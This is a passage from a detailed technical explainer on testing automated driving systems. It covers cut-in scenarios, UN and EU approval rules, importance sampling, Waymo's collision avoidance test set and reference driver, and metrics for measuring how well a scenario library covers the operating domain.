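The rate also depends on where the developer records. If a developer added 63 hours on empty roads without a single cut-in, the average would fall to 2.4 cut-ins an hour. The requirement would then be weaker even though the recorded cut-ins were the same, because the range for a threshold of 0.1 an hour would have to include only 95.8% of them instead of 97.9%. De Gelder and Op den Camp's method assumes that the drives match the ODD, so the developer has to show that they do.

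The most serious risk is that a developer uses the range to excuse a failure. An ADS that hits the car doing 20 m/s has failed, but a developer who chose the higher threshold could call the crash unforeseeable. Regulation 157 limits this excuse by also requiring the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. Tests should therefore continue beyond the foreseeable range, where the requirement might be to reduce the impact speed as far as possible. Developers should also fix the threshold before they know which tests the ADS fails.

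### Which collisions are preventable

Recordings are good evidence of how other drivers will behave around an ADS, but much weaker evidence of how the ADS should respond. The driver of the recording car may have followed too closely or looked away for a moment, and a system that copied the typical response would copy these faults too. Regulators therefore compare the ADS with a driver who pays attention.

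De Gelder and Op den Camp modelled a driver whose reaction time averages 0.92 s, with a standard deviation of 0.28 s, and who can brake at up to 6 m/s². Because the reaction time varies, the same cut-in can end in a crash in one simulation and not in another. They repeated each scenario until they were 99% sure whether the driver crashed more or less than half the time, which took at least seven runs, or until they reached 100 runs. In the cut-in by the car travelling at 20 m/s, the driver would have to brake fully within 0.67 s to avoid contact. Fewer than one in five reaction times would be that short, so the collision counts as unpreventable if the limit is a crash in half the runs.

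Regulation 157 handles cut-ins differently. Its original 2021 text, which Lexploria reproduces, requires the ADS to avoid a slower car that cuts in at a constant speed if the time to collision is long enough:

time to collision > Δv ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The time to collision is measured when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking, and the car's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 s before that. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the limit is 0.77 s, far below the 4 s in the running example. At 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 s. The 15 m gap gives 1.5 s at that speed, so the regulation requires the ADS to avoid this collision, which the simple model at the start of this section treated as unavoidable.

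Most of the difference comes from when timing starts. Under the regulation, the ADS has already had at least 0.72 s to detect the car, so it needs only another 0.35 s before it brakes. Even braking at 5 m/s², it would then avoid contact with 1.5 m to spare. A requirement such as "avoid contact if the gap is at least 20 m" is incomplete unless it also defines when to measure the gap.

The reference driver in the regulation's annex on critical scenarios notices the other car when it has drifted 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and 0.75 s to start braking, and reaches full braking of 7.6 m/s² after a further 0.6 s. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this driver needs a gap of about 21 m on noticing the drift to avoid a collision. According to de Gelder and Op den Camp, an amendment to the regulation contains two driver models, so which collisions count as preventable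 can depend on the model a developer uses.

The original text also sets a minimum following distance, based on a time gap that rises from 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h, where the distance is 26.7 m. The ADS cannot always keep this distance because another driver can cut in, so a usable requirement has to give it time to restore the distance.

According to Kusano and colleagues, ISO 34502 lets a developer set the goal as either a maximum rate, such as fewer than one hazardous behaviour in a given number of hours, or a reference driver whose performance the ADS must match. An ADS can meet a maximum rate despite failing badly in one kind of scenario, if it does well in all the others. Comparing it with a reference driver gives a pass or fail for each event but doesn't measure the overall level of risk. Waymo combines the two methods, with an attentive, sober driver as its reference.

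### What approval rules ask for

Regulators want evidence from several kinds of test because each has weaknesses. The draft described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) follows the UN's multi-pillar approach, which combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads with a documented safety case and monitoring after launch. For the cut-in, simulation can cover thousands of combinations of gap and speed, and a few track tests can check whether the simulated braking is realistic. Driving on real roads adds unstaged cut-ins. Monitoring can show how often vehicles in service encounter cut-ins outside the range the developer assumed.

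In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs approval of fully automated vehicles, with separate requirements for normal traffic, critical situations, the boundaries of the ODD, and failures. Even a large scenario set would leave most of these uncovered if it contained only cut-ins. According to its introduction, the regulation sets parameters for the relevant traffic scenarios, as well as criteria for judging whether the safety concept addresses them and whether the manufacturer's test results, including simulations, are valid.

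The newest rules give developers more freedom but require them to justify more. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. One of them, UN Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

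The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British consultation, quotes its central standard, that an ADS must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful" person. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that an authority or assessor reviews the manufacturer's claims, arguments and evidence. A developer who considers only cut-ins by cars travelling at 70% or more of the ego vehicle's speed would have to defend that limit to a reviewer.

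GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that would let manufacturers define a competent and careful driver using a reference driver, a list of expected behaviours or both. The guidance does not favour any approach, but it calls for careful selection and interpretation of data on human drivers. This flexibility suits very different vehicles, but two manufacturers could derive different limits from the same traffic and both win approval.

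The British government also proposes the standard of a careful and competent driver. It argues that such a driver is better than the average one, since the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. Some respondents considered the standard too low for machines that never get tired. People in public workshops found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous. They described good driving in terms of behaviour rather than crash statistics, and their descriptions don't translate directly into numerical requirements, such as a gap in metres.

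Countries outside the agreement behind Regulation 185, including the United States, can adopt a parallel global technical regulation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is then expected to start adding all or part of the regulation to its national rules, and can give notice if it cannot.

### Tracing requirements to logs and tests

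A reviewer who asks why the limit is 70% needs to follow it back to the recordings, and a reviewer who asks whether the ADS meets it needs to follow it forward to the tests. ASAM's *Workflows for test engineers* describes a simple rule for the forward link: every test case must refer to a requirement, so that engineers can trace each result to the reason for the test. For the cut-in, a full chain could look like this:

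| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | No collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable |
| Recordings | 297 cut-ins in 63 hours, with log numbers and the version of the search rules |
| Foreseeable range | Other car at 70% of the ego vehicle's speed or more, at a threshold of 0.1 per hour |
| Requirement | At 30 m/s, avoid contact with a car that enters the lane at 21 m/s or more, if the gap at that moment is at least 17.1 m |
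| Tests | The other car at 21 m/s with gaps of 17.1 m and 25 m; also 15 m, to measure the impact speed |
| Results | Software version, simulator, pass or fail, impact speed |

Engineers can also use the chain to find untested requirements, which have no evidence that the system meets them, and tests that may be unnecessary because they aren't linked to any requirement.

Language models can help derive test cases from regulations. *Think Inside the Chunk* (2026) gives a model passages from UN Regulation 152, on automatic emergency braking, and asks for every test case involving a stationary car, a moving car or a pedestrian. The list has to be complete because the testing body may pick any speed in the regulation's range. An engineer still has to check the list against the regulation, since a missing speed would not cause an error message.

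Ordinary drives can also show whether an ADS meets its requirements. Applied Intuition, which sells software for developing automated vehicles, describes a tool for this in *How AV and ADAS Systems Engineers Can Use Public Road Drive Data* (2021). The software tags each log, finds events that match a requirement, and marks each one as a pass or a fail. An engineer might search for cut-ins by slower cars where the time to collision is below a set value, then check whether the vehicle braked and kept its distance. The company contrasts this with having someone in the car tag events during the drive, which can't cover requirements written afterwards. It gives no figures on how many violations the tool finds or misses.

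In *Validating Behavioral Requirements, Conditions, and Rules of Autonomous Systems with Scenario-Based Testing*, Schallau and Naujokat (2022) recorded drives in the CARLA simulator, split them by road, and checked each piece against rules written in formal logic. One condition identifies junctions where the ego vehicle must give way, and a separate check tests whether it did. Without this separation, a drive in which the vehicle never had to give way could be mistaken for one in which it always did so correctly. A report of zero failures should therefore include the number of events checked.

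The simulated recordings had none of the labelling errors common in real logs. Later work by Schallau's group on model cars, described earlier, showed that such checks can expose real faults, but that work was also small in scale. Some rules are too vague for software to check as written. Schallau and Naujokat give the example of a German law against driving so slowly, without good reason, that it impedes traffic. An engineer first has to decide what counts as "slowly" and "good reason", and record those decisions too.

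Requirements also change when the data change. Suppose engineers correct some labels and the lower limit for cut-ins falls from 70% to 68% of the ego vehicle's speed. At 30 m/s, the largest foreseeable closing speed rises from 9 m/s to 9.6 m/s, and the gap needed rises from 17.1 m to 18.8 m. Engineers can use the links to find every requirement and test that used the old limit, then add a test at the new limit and run it on the current software.

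## Selecting a representative test set

After engineers write a requirement for each kind of cut-in, they still have to decide how many tests of each kind to run. A library may contain thousands of cut-ins, and sampling can produce any number of new ones, but a developer has only weeks to evaluate each software version. Most people in the field agree that the tests should be "representative", but they use the word in three ways.

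### Three meanings of "representative"

Suppose a developer can run 1,000 cut-in tests. The set is representative in the first sense if it matches how often things happen on the road. If 1% of cut-ins involve a motorcycle, and 10% of those happen in rain, the set has ten tests with a motorcycle, one of them in rain. The share of tests that end in a crash is then an estimate of the share of cut-ins that end in a crash on the road. But most of the tests will be like the cut-in at 20 m, where braking at 0.6 m/s² is enough, and any working ADS will pass them.

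In the second sense, a representative set includes every relevant kind of cut-in. The developer might list 20 kinds and run 50 tests of each, so that an ADS that handles motorcycles badly in rain is likely to fail at least once. The overall pass rate then no longer estimates the pass rate for cut-ins on real roads, because motorcycles in rain make up 5% of the tests but only 0.1% of real cut-ins.

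In the third meaning, the tests concentrate on difficult cases, such as a slow car that pulls in 8 m ahead. This is the quickest way to find the limits of an ADS and to compare two good versions of it, but it makes any system look more dangerous than it is.

One set can't serve all three purposes, because each requires a given scenario to make up a different share of the tests. Making the set bigger doesn't solve the problem, because a set that matched real frequencies and had 50 tests of motorcycles in rain would need 50,000 cut-ins.

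### Weighting the results of a hard test set

A developer can still estimate a crash rate from a set full of difficult cases by correcting for how much more often they appear in the tests than on the road. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Each crash in a test counts in proportion to a weight:

crash probability ≈ (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × cᵢ

wᵢ = p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of tests, and cᵢ is 1 if test i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wᵢ is the probability p of scenario xᵢ on the road divided by its probability q in the test set. In the invented example below, a developer sorts cut-ins by how hard the ego vehicle has to brake and runs 1,000 tests, most of them difficult.

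| Braking needed | Share on the road (p) | Share of tests (q) | Tests | Crashes | Weight (p ÷ q) | Crashes × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 m/s² | 98.9% | 20% | 200 | 0 | 4.945 | 0 |
| 3 to 6 m/s² | 1% | 40% | 400 | 4 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Over 6 m/s² | 0.1% | 40% | 400 | 40 | 0.0025 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 44 | | 0.2 |

Without weights, the ADS appears to crash in 4.4% of cut-ins. The weighted estimate is 0.2 ÷ 1,000, or two crashes in 10,000 cut-ins, which is 220 times lower. A set of 1,000 tests that matched real frequencies would probably have produced no crashes. Matching the precision of the weighted estimate would take about 74,000 such tests, assuming the ADS never crashes in easy cut-ins.

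That assumption is the weak point. Each of the 200 easy tests represents so much real driving that a single crash among them would have raised the estimate 26-fold. Even if a vehicle passes all 200, its crash rate in easy cut-ins could be as high as about 1.5%. This matters because *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A developer who tests mainly difficult cases therefore needs other evidence about routine driving.

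The weights also have to be accurate. If the hardest cut-ins made up 0.3% of the total instead of 0.1%, the estimated crash rate would double. Recorded drives are the natural source of these shares, but they contain few extreme events. Scenarios that engineers add from crash records or their own knowledge may have no known frequency, so nobody can calculate a weight for them.

Some researchers avoid the problem by ignoring how often scenarios occur. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring how much of the space of possible scenarios is dangerous for a vehicle. The method doesn't need a large traffic dataset and can show whether a new software version has shrunk the dangerous region. But it gives a cut-in that happens every day the same importance as one that happens once in a century, so the result can't replace a crash rate.

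### Measuring how closely generated scenarios match real ones

When the tests come from sampling, the developer also needs to know whether the sampled cut-ins resemble real ones. *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022) presents a score for this based on the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, which treats two sets of scenarios as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other.

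For example, suppose three real cut-ins have gaps of 8, 15 and 24 m, and three generated ones have gaps of 9, 15 and 22 m. Matching each generated gap to the nearest real one gives differences of 1, 0 and 2 m, so the average distance is 1 m. The published method does the same with every parameter at once, after scaling them so that speeds and distances are comparable. It therefore detects unrealistic combinations of speed and gap even when the individual values are realistic.

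Software could score well by simply copying the recorded events, which would add no variety. To prevent this, the researchers generate scenarios from 80% of the recordings, compare them with the other 20%, and add a penalty:

score = D(held back, generated) + 0.25 × [D(held back, generated) − D(used, generated)]

D is the distance between two sets, and a lower score is better. If the generated scenarios are much closer to the recordings used to make them than to the recordings held back, the term in brackets is large and the score gets worse.

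The team tried this on 63 hours of driving. For a lead vehicle that brakes, copying the recordings scored 0.97, while sampling new events described by four parameters scored 0.84. For cut-ins, three parameters derived from the data scored 1.30, while a more conventional description, in which the other car keeps a constant speed, scored 1.70. To check the penalty, the team repeated the test with artificial cut-ins, for which it could create as many held-back examples as it liked. The score's correlation with the true distance was about 0.99 with the penalty and 0.82 without it.

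The score is a good way to choose between methods of generating typical traffic, but it changes little when the generated set misses the events that matter most for safety. If the set replaces one 5 m gap in 1,000 real cut-ins with a 20 m gap, the average distance grows by only 0.015 m. De Gelder and colleagues also warn that if the recordings contain no reckless cut-ins, their method is unlikely to generate any, even with importance sampling. Their cut-in results rest on only 289 events, 58 of them held back.

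### How Waymo builds its set of conflicts

The fullest published account of a company's test set is still the 2022 paper on Waymo's collision avoidance testing, which concentrates on difficult cases. Kusano and colleagues start with a scenario description language, a fixed vocabulary for the type of road user, where it starts and ends, its manoeuvre, the road layout and any signs or signals. They combine these terms systematically to produce a long list of possible encounters.

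Engineers then remove the combinations that the ADS will not meet or that cannot lead to a conflict. If the ODD has no unprotected left turns, they drop every scenario in which the ADS makes one. They also drop cases where the paths never cross, such as an oncoming car turning right while the ADS turns right. They expand the remaining scenarios with "salient factors" that could make the task harder, including a hidden road user, a steep hill or a low sun.

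Next, the engineers check the list against crash records to make sure it includes every known type of crash. They use three national US databases, but police reports contain little detail about the seconds before impact, so they also use dashcam footage and naturalistic driving studies, in which volunteers drive cars fitted with cameras and sensors. These recordings, along with Waymo's own logs, supply realistic speeds and accelerations for the other road users.

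When Waymo enters a new area, it starts with the scenarios it already has. For its services in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it started with the set for Chandler, a Phoenix suburb. The new area had lower speed limits and no roundabouts, so engineers could remove some scenarios. To find missing scenarios, they analysed drives there by Waymo vehicles with trained specialists at the wheel.

Real conflicts were too rare in these drives to count, so the engineers looked for conditions that could lead to one. They then compared the results with Chandler:

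| What the drives showed | Compared with Chandler | Scenarios added |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 8 to 9 times as many | See the rows below |
| More than 20 pedestrians within 10 s | About 50 times likelier in San Francisco | One person or a group breaks away from a crowd, at a crossing or between junctions |
| Scooter and skateboard riders passing within 3 m at over 5 m/s | 17 times as frequent | A rider leaves a crossing suddenly or travels against the traffic |
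| Street parking (from map data) | 34% more | A pedestrian appears from behind a double-parked vehicle or jumps from the back of a delivery truck |

This is a sensible use of recorded drives, because a count of crowds is far more reliable than a count of near-crashes. But it relies on the judgement that crowds are a good sign of danger. The frequencies affected only which scenarios the engineers added, not the weights in the final score.

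Waymo checks its test set against events on the road. When a specialist takes over from the ADS, engineers simulate what would have happened otherwise. Before the San Francisco and Phoenix launch, they reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which another road user had started the conflict. The existing set did not cover 106 of them (25%), and in 46 of those a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way. Engineers added scenarios for the missing events. The gap is large for a set that already drew on crash records, expert analysis and years of driving, and it strongly supports testing with a specialist on board before removing the driver.

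Most of the scenarios began on a closed track, where drivers and pedestrians acted out a conflict while a Waymo vehicle recorded it. Engineers can then edit the recording to make the conflict harder, so nobody has to take part in a real near-crash. They create scenarios entirely by computer when the speeds are too high to stage safely or the track lacks the right kind of junction.

### The reference driver and the pass rule

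Waymo calls its sober, attentive reference driver NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict). The model's reaction time comes from recordings of people who had their eyes on the road when something surprising happened. After reacting, the simulated driver tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and Waymo counts the best result, although a real driver has to choose one without knowing the outcome.

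This comparison is demanding because the model reduced the responding road user's risk of serious injury by 84% in reconstructions of fatal crashes. Waymo also gives the model a shorter reaction time in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than in conflicts with vehicles, which makes the test stricter where injuries are more likely.

Engineers sort the scenarios into safety groups by the type of conflict and the other road user. In each group, the ADS must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than the reference driver. A collision between vehicles counts as a serious injury event if an injury model gives at least a 5% probability of serious injury. The threshold is 10% for riders and adult pedestrians, and 1.5% for child pedestrians.

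The groups prevent good results with cars from hiding poor results with pedestrians, but an ADS can still fail individual tests that the reference driver passes. Suppose a group has 400 cut-ins, and the reference driver crashes in 80 of them. An ADS would pass with 75 crashes, even if the reference driver avoided crashing in 15 of those tests. Kusano and colleagues think it would be impractical to require the ADS to do better than the reference driver in every variation, partly because the reference driver has an advantage in choosing a manoeuvre.

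The rule works only if better drivers fail fewer of the scenarios than worse ones. If every driver passes or every driver crashes, the ADS will match the reference driver however well or badly it drives. Waymo therefore runs the reference driver with several reaction times and applies a z-test, which checks whether the difference between two failure rates is larger than chance would explain.

Suppose the normal reference driver crashes in 20% of a group's scenarios and a slightly slower one in 24%. With 100 scenarios, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) = 4 percentage points, so z = 4 ÷ 4 = 1, and the difference could easily be due to chance. With 400 scenarios, the standard error falls to 2 points and z rises to 2, just above the usual cutoff of 1.96. The engineers would need to add scenarios until the group passed this check. Because the check uses only the reference driver's results,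 they have less opportunity to pick scenarios that suit the ADS.

### Results in San Francisco and Phoenix

The set for San Francisco and Phoenix had over 13,000 scenarios in 35 safety groups, an average of about 370 per group. Pedestrians or cyclists featured in 48% of them, and the rest involved vehicles. The ADS met the pass rule for both collisions and serious injuries. Waymo reran the whole set with simulated light fog because the service would operate in such conditions.

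To check the simulator, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software before each launch of a driverless service. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track, and in most runs the simulated vehicle must be level with or ahead of the real one. These conditions make it less likely that the simulator overstates the ADS's performance. But the track tests use soft mannequins that the vehicle can hit safely, so they do not directly check the simulation of conflicts with other vehicles, including cut-ins.

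Someone still has to interpret the results. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, the new software had more simulated collisions than the previous version because it braked early and hard where the old one had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. Relative to the reference driver, whose results had also changed, the increase was only one collision. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and made no changes. That may well have been right, but a reader who saw only the pass mark wouldn't know that a judgement had been needed.

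The tests also end with the first conflict, so the method doesn't estimate the risk of a later collision, such as a van hitting the ADS from behind after it brakes hard for a car that cuts in. A separate rule excludes impacts to the rear of the ADS, and impacts while it is stationary, from the collision count but not from the injury count.

The most important limit, which Kusano and colleagues state, is that the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the results can't give a crash rate. If a group contains 50 versions of a common conflict and 50 of a very rare one, both sets count equally toward the score. Passing means that the ADS did at least as well as an attentive driver in that collection of conflicts.

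Waymo prefers a fixed test set because it can compare software versions on the same scenarios, while a method that keeps searching for new failures gives each version a different test. But the more developers use the set to check individual software changes, the more the software may come to fit those scenarios, much as a sampling method can fit the recordings it learned from. Holding back some scenarios until the final evaluation would reduce this risk.

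### Separate tests for separate questions

Waymo has since described how the collision tests fit with its other evidence. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that Waymo considers before it approves a release. Three of them correspond roughly to the three meanings of "representative":

| Meaning | Waymo's criterion | What Waymo assesses |
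|---|---|---|
| Concentrating on what is difficult | Collision avoidance testing | Results against the reference driver, with a minimum score for each group |
| Matching how often things happen | Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Including every relevant kind | High severity assessment | Coverage of foreseeable scenarios with high injury potential, and how often new ones turn up |

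The predicted collision rate comes from real and simulated collisions and near-collisions during testing and earlier service. One method is the "simulated deployment" that Waymo (2020) describes, in which engineers replay large amounts of recorded driving with the new software to cover the routine driving that the collision tests leave out. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that no single metric can establish safety. The company has disclosed what its twelve criteria measure but not their targets, so outsiders can't tell what result would stop a release.

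Waymo's *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023) also concludes that crashing less often than the average human driver isn't enough to show that an ADS is free of unreasonable risk.

Other companies have published less. Favarò and colleagues mention safety frameworks from Aurora and from Gatik, which develops automated trucks. Liu and colleagues reviewed disclosures by Waymo, Cruise and Aurora and found the details of their test procedures largely inaccessible. On-road results could show whether a company's predictions were right. But in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (December 2025), Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo researchers count only one company that had released enough data for a rigorous analysis.

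Scanlon and colleagues also describe why a test set's weights go out of date. When one ADS service in San Francisco expanded, its driving shifted to denser areas. Human drivers' crash rate was below the county average in the areas the service first covered, but over 30% above that average in the areas it covered after the commercial launch. A developer that kept the old weights would underestimate the risk of the larger service.

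Liu and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, propose that an independent body run two tests. The first checks whether a vehicle has a particular skill, such as responding to a cut-in. It ignores how often each case occurs, because a vehicle with the skill should avoid every avoidable crash. The second measures the vehicle's crash rate over whole trips in simulated traffic. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator, argues that crash rates from predefined scenarios are unreliable because the scenarios don't follow the distribution of natural traffic.

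For the cut-in test, the team took 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2 and sorted combinations of gap and relative speed by the braking they require. They left out trivial cases and those that need harder braking than any recorded driver managed, then sampled most densely among the difficult cases that remained. This gave 36 tests, each run three times. The claimed 95% confidence depends on the assumption that a vehicle that passes one test will probably pass very similar ones.

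In the second test, the simulator identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash at each moment and makes it behave dangerously more often than it would in reality. Importance sampling then corrects the result using weights multiplied together over the whole encounter.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tried both tests on Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware passed all 36 cut-in tests but overreacted in 81% of them. It had only six of the 14 skills. In the simulated trips it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. The trips also exposed a fault that made the vehicle stop unexpectedly at some roundabouts, which the developers then fixed.

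The crash rate is reliable only if the simulated traffic is realistic. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. However, the team had adjusted these drivers' mistakes to match crash data, which partly explains the agreement. As with other traffic models, a good match with crash records doesn't show whether the simulated drivers would react realistically to an ADS.

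### When a quick reaction is not enough

A crash in January 2026 raised doubts about the reference driver as a standard. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica. She had got out of a car in a queue and was crossing quickly between vehicles. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

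Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the ADS braked the vehicle to under 6 mph before it hit a child, while the company's model of an attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety researcher and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful driver would have slowed down earlier because of the school drop-off, or taken another route. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, wanted Waymo to release the video so that others could see what the child was doing before she appeared. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the vehicle was cautious enough.

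Waymo's figures lend some support to Koopman's point. If the vehicle braked at a constant rate, the same braking would have stopped a car travelling at about 16 mph in the same distance. Slowing by 1 or 2 mph beforehand might therefore have prevented the contact, although this rough calculation assumes the child would have been in the same place.

The collision avoidance tests start with a conflict that somebody else has caused. If the reference driver begins at the same speed as the ADS, as seems to have happened in Waymo's comparison, the result shows which of them reacts better, but not whether both were going too fast. A crash-rate test can cover the choice of speed, because the vehicle sets its own speed before anyone steps out, but only if the simulated traffic includes enough school drop-offs. Engineers could also run the same street without a child stepping out and check how fast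 the vehicle passes the queue.

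## Measuring how much of the operating domain is covered

A test set can include only the situations that the library represents, so a developer needs to know how much of the ODD the library covers. Engineers often confuse this with whether the library includes everything relevant in the recordings. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) separates the two questions and proposes ways to measure each.

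Gaps in the recordings and gaps in the tagging need different remedies. Suppose a developer records only in dry weather, and the software finds every cut-in. The library covers the recordings well but has no cut-ins in rain, so the developer has to record drives in rain. If the recordings do include rain but the software misses motorcycles that cut in, the developer needs better search rules rather than more driving.

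### Counting tags in each category

To measure coverage of the ODD, de Gelder and colleagues count how many scenarios in each category have each tag. The tags should come from the ODD description. The developer sets a target n for every pair of tag and category, and calculates:

coverage(n) = (1 ÷ (n × |L| × |C|)) × Σ min(n, N(L, C))

Here |L| is the number of tags, |C| is the number of categories, and N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C that have tag L. The sum runs over every pair of tag and category. Taking the minimum prevents a surplus in one pair from making up for a shortage in another. For example, if the target is ten and a library has 870 cut-ins by day and four at night, only ten of the daytime cut-ins count, so coverage for those two tags is (10 + 4) ÷ 20 = 70%.

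The team tested the metrics on highD, the drone recordings of German motorways. They treated each vehicle as the ego vehicle once and assumed it could detect everything within 100 m. They cut each drive off 100 m before the end of the vehicle's track, because vehicles further ahead would already have left the drone's view. This gave 109,986 short drives, in which the software found about 237,000 scenarios in ten categories. The largest category was a lead vehicle cruising, with 102,308 scenarios. There were 2,992 cut-ins and 819 cases of the ego vehicle merging between two others.

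The 18 tags described the surrounding vehicles' type, position, relative speed and activity. With ten categories, this makes 180 pairs, or cells. Every cell contained at least ten scenarios, so coverage at n = 10 was 100%. The published counts also give the coverage for higher targets:

| Target per cell (n) | Cells below the target | Coverage, all categories | Coverage, merging between two vehicles |
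|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 4 | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 9 | 96.6% | 81.4% |
| 300 | 15 | 94.5% | 78.5% |

At n = 20, full coverage requires 20 scenarios in each of the 180 cells, or 3,600 in total. Four cells have only 17, 13, 12 and 15 scenarios, so 23 are missing and coverage is 1 − 23 ÷ 3,600 = 99.4%.

Those four cells are among the more worrying situations in the data. In three of them, the ego vehicle merges between two others while another vehicle is alongside on the left (17), changes lane to the left (13) or changes lane to the right (15). In the fourth, the ego vehicle changes lane with a vehicle behind it in the next lane while another vehicle moves right (12). Two drivers may then be heading for the same space. An average over 180 cells hides this shortage. If one cell had no scenarios and all the others met the target, coverage would still be 99.4%. A developer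 should therefore report the cells with the fewest scenarios along with the average.

The counts can also mislead because a scenario gets a tag if any nearby vehicle fits it. All 2,992 cut-ins have the tag "car" and 2,273 have the tag "truck", but this doesn't show how many trucks cut in. One vehicle's lane change can occur near several ego vehicles, so 13 scenarios may come from fewer than 13 separate events.

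The 100% at n = 10 applies only to the 18 tags, none of which describes weather, lighting or road layout. The highD team flew its drone only on sunny, windless days, so if a developer added the tags "rain" and "night", all 20 new cells would be empty and coverage at n = 10 would fall to 180 ÷ 200 = 90%. The lower score would better reflect what a motorway ODD requires.

### Counting moments and road users

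De Gelder and colleagues propose three metrics for coverage of the recordings. Time-based coverage measures how much of the driving falls within a scenario:

coverage(n) = (1 ÷ (n × |T|)) × Σ min(n, M(t))

T is the set of all moments in the data, and M(t) is the number of scenarios under way at moment t. At n = 1, the result is the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario. A higher n is useful where developers expect several scenarios to overlap.

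Actor-based coverage is the share of relevant road users that take part in at least one scenario:

coverage = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A|

A is the set of relevant road users, for instance everyone who comes within 100 m of the ego vehicle, and B is the set of road users in at least one scenario. But a car might pass close to the ego vehicle and take part in a scenario only later, when it is far away. Actor-over-time coverage therefore considers only the moments when each road user is relevant:

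coverage = (1 ÷ |A|) × Σ [(1 ÷ |Tₐ|) × Σ min(1, K(a, t))]

Tₐ is the set of moments when road user a is relevant, and K(a, t) is the number of scenarios that include a at moment t. The inner sum is over those moments, and the outer sum is over all relevant road users.

The cut-in shows how the results can differ. Suppose a 20 s stretch of the log has no lead vehicle for the first 6 s. The car then takes 5 s to change lane and stays ahead of the ego vehicle for the last 9 s. A truck in the next lane and a van behind the ego vehicle are within 100 m throughout. The library has only the categories "cut-in" and "lead vehicle cruising".

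| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time-based (n = 1) | 14 s ÷ 20 s | 70% |
| Actor-based | 1 of 3 vehicles | 33% |
| Actor-over-time | (14 ÷ 20 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 | 23% |

The low actor-based scores draw attention to the van, which matters if the ADS brakes hard for the car that cut in.

In the highD test, about 75% of moments fell within at least one scenario. In the rest, the ego vehicle had no other vehicle nearby, or none that fit any of the ten categories. Adding a category for "no leading vehicle" would raise this share to 100%.

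For the actor-based metrics, the team drew an imaginary box around the ego vehicle and varied its size. They counted a vehicle in the box as covered only if a scenario needs it to happen, such as the car that changes lane in a cut-in. For vehicles ahead in the ego vehicle's own lane, coverage was 100% only when the box reached no further than 10 m. At 15 m, the box also included vehicles in front of the lead vehicle, especially in traffic jams, and these are not part of any of the ten categories. Such a vehicle can still matter, for example if it stops and the lead vehicle swerves around it at the last moment.

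Coverage dropped substantially when the box included the neighbouring lanes, because vehicles there count mainly when they overtake the ego vehicle or it overtakes them. Vehicles two lanes away never counted. Extending the box behind the ego vehicle also lowered coverage, since the scenario categories rarely involve a vehicle that stays behind. In these larger boxes, actor-over-time coverage was generally slightly lower than actor-based coverage, so vehicles that took part in a scenario did not do so the whole time they were in the box.

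### High scores from poor libraries

A scenario library can reach 100% time-based coverage without containing any information about what other road users did. De Gelder and colleagues give the example of a library with two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", which together cover every moment of driving.

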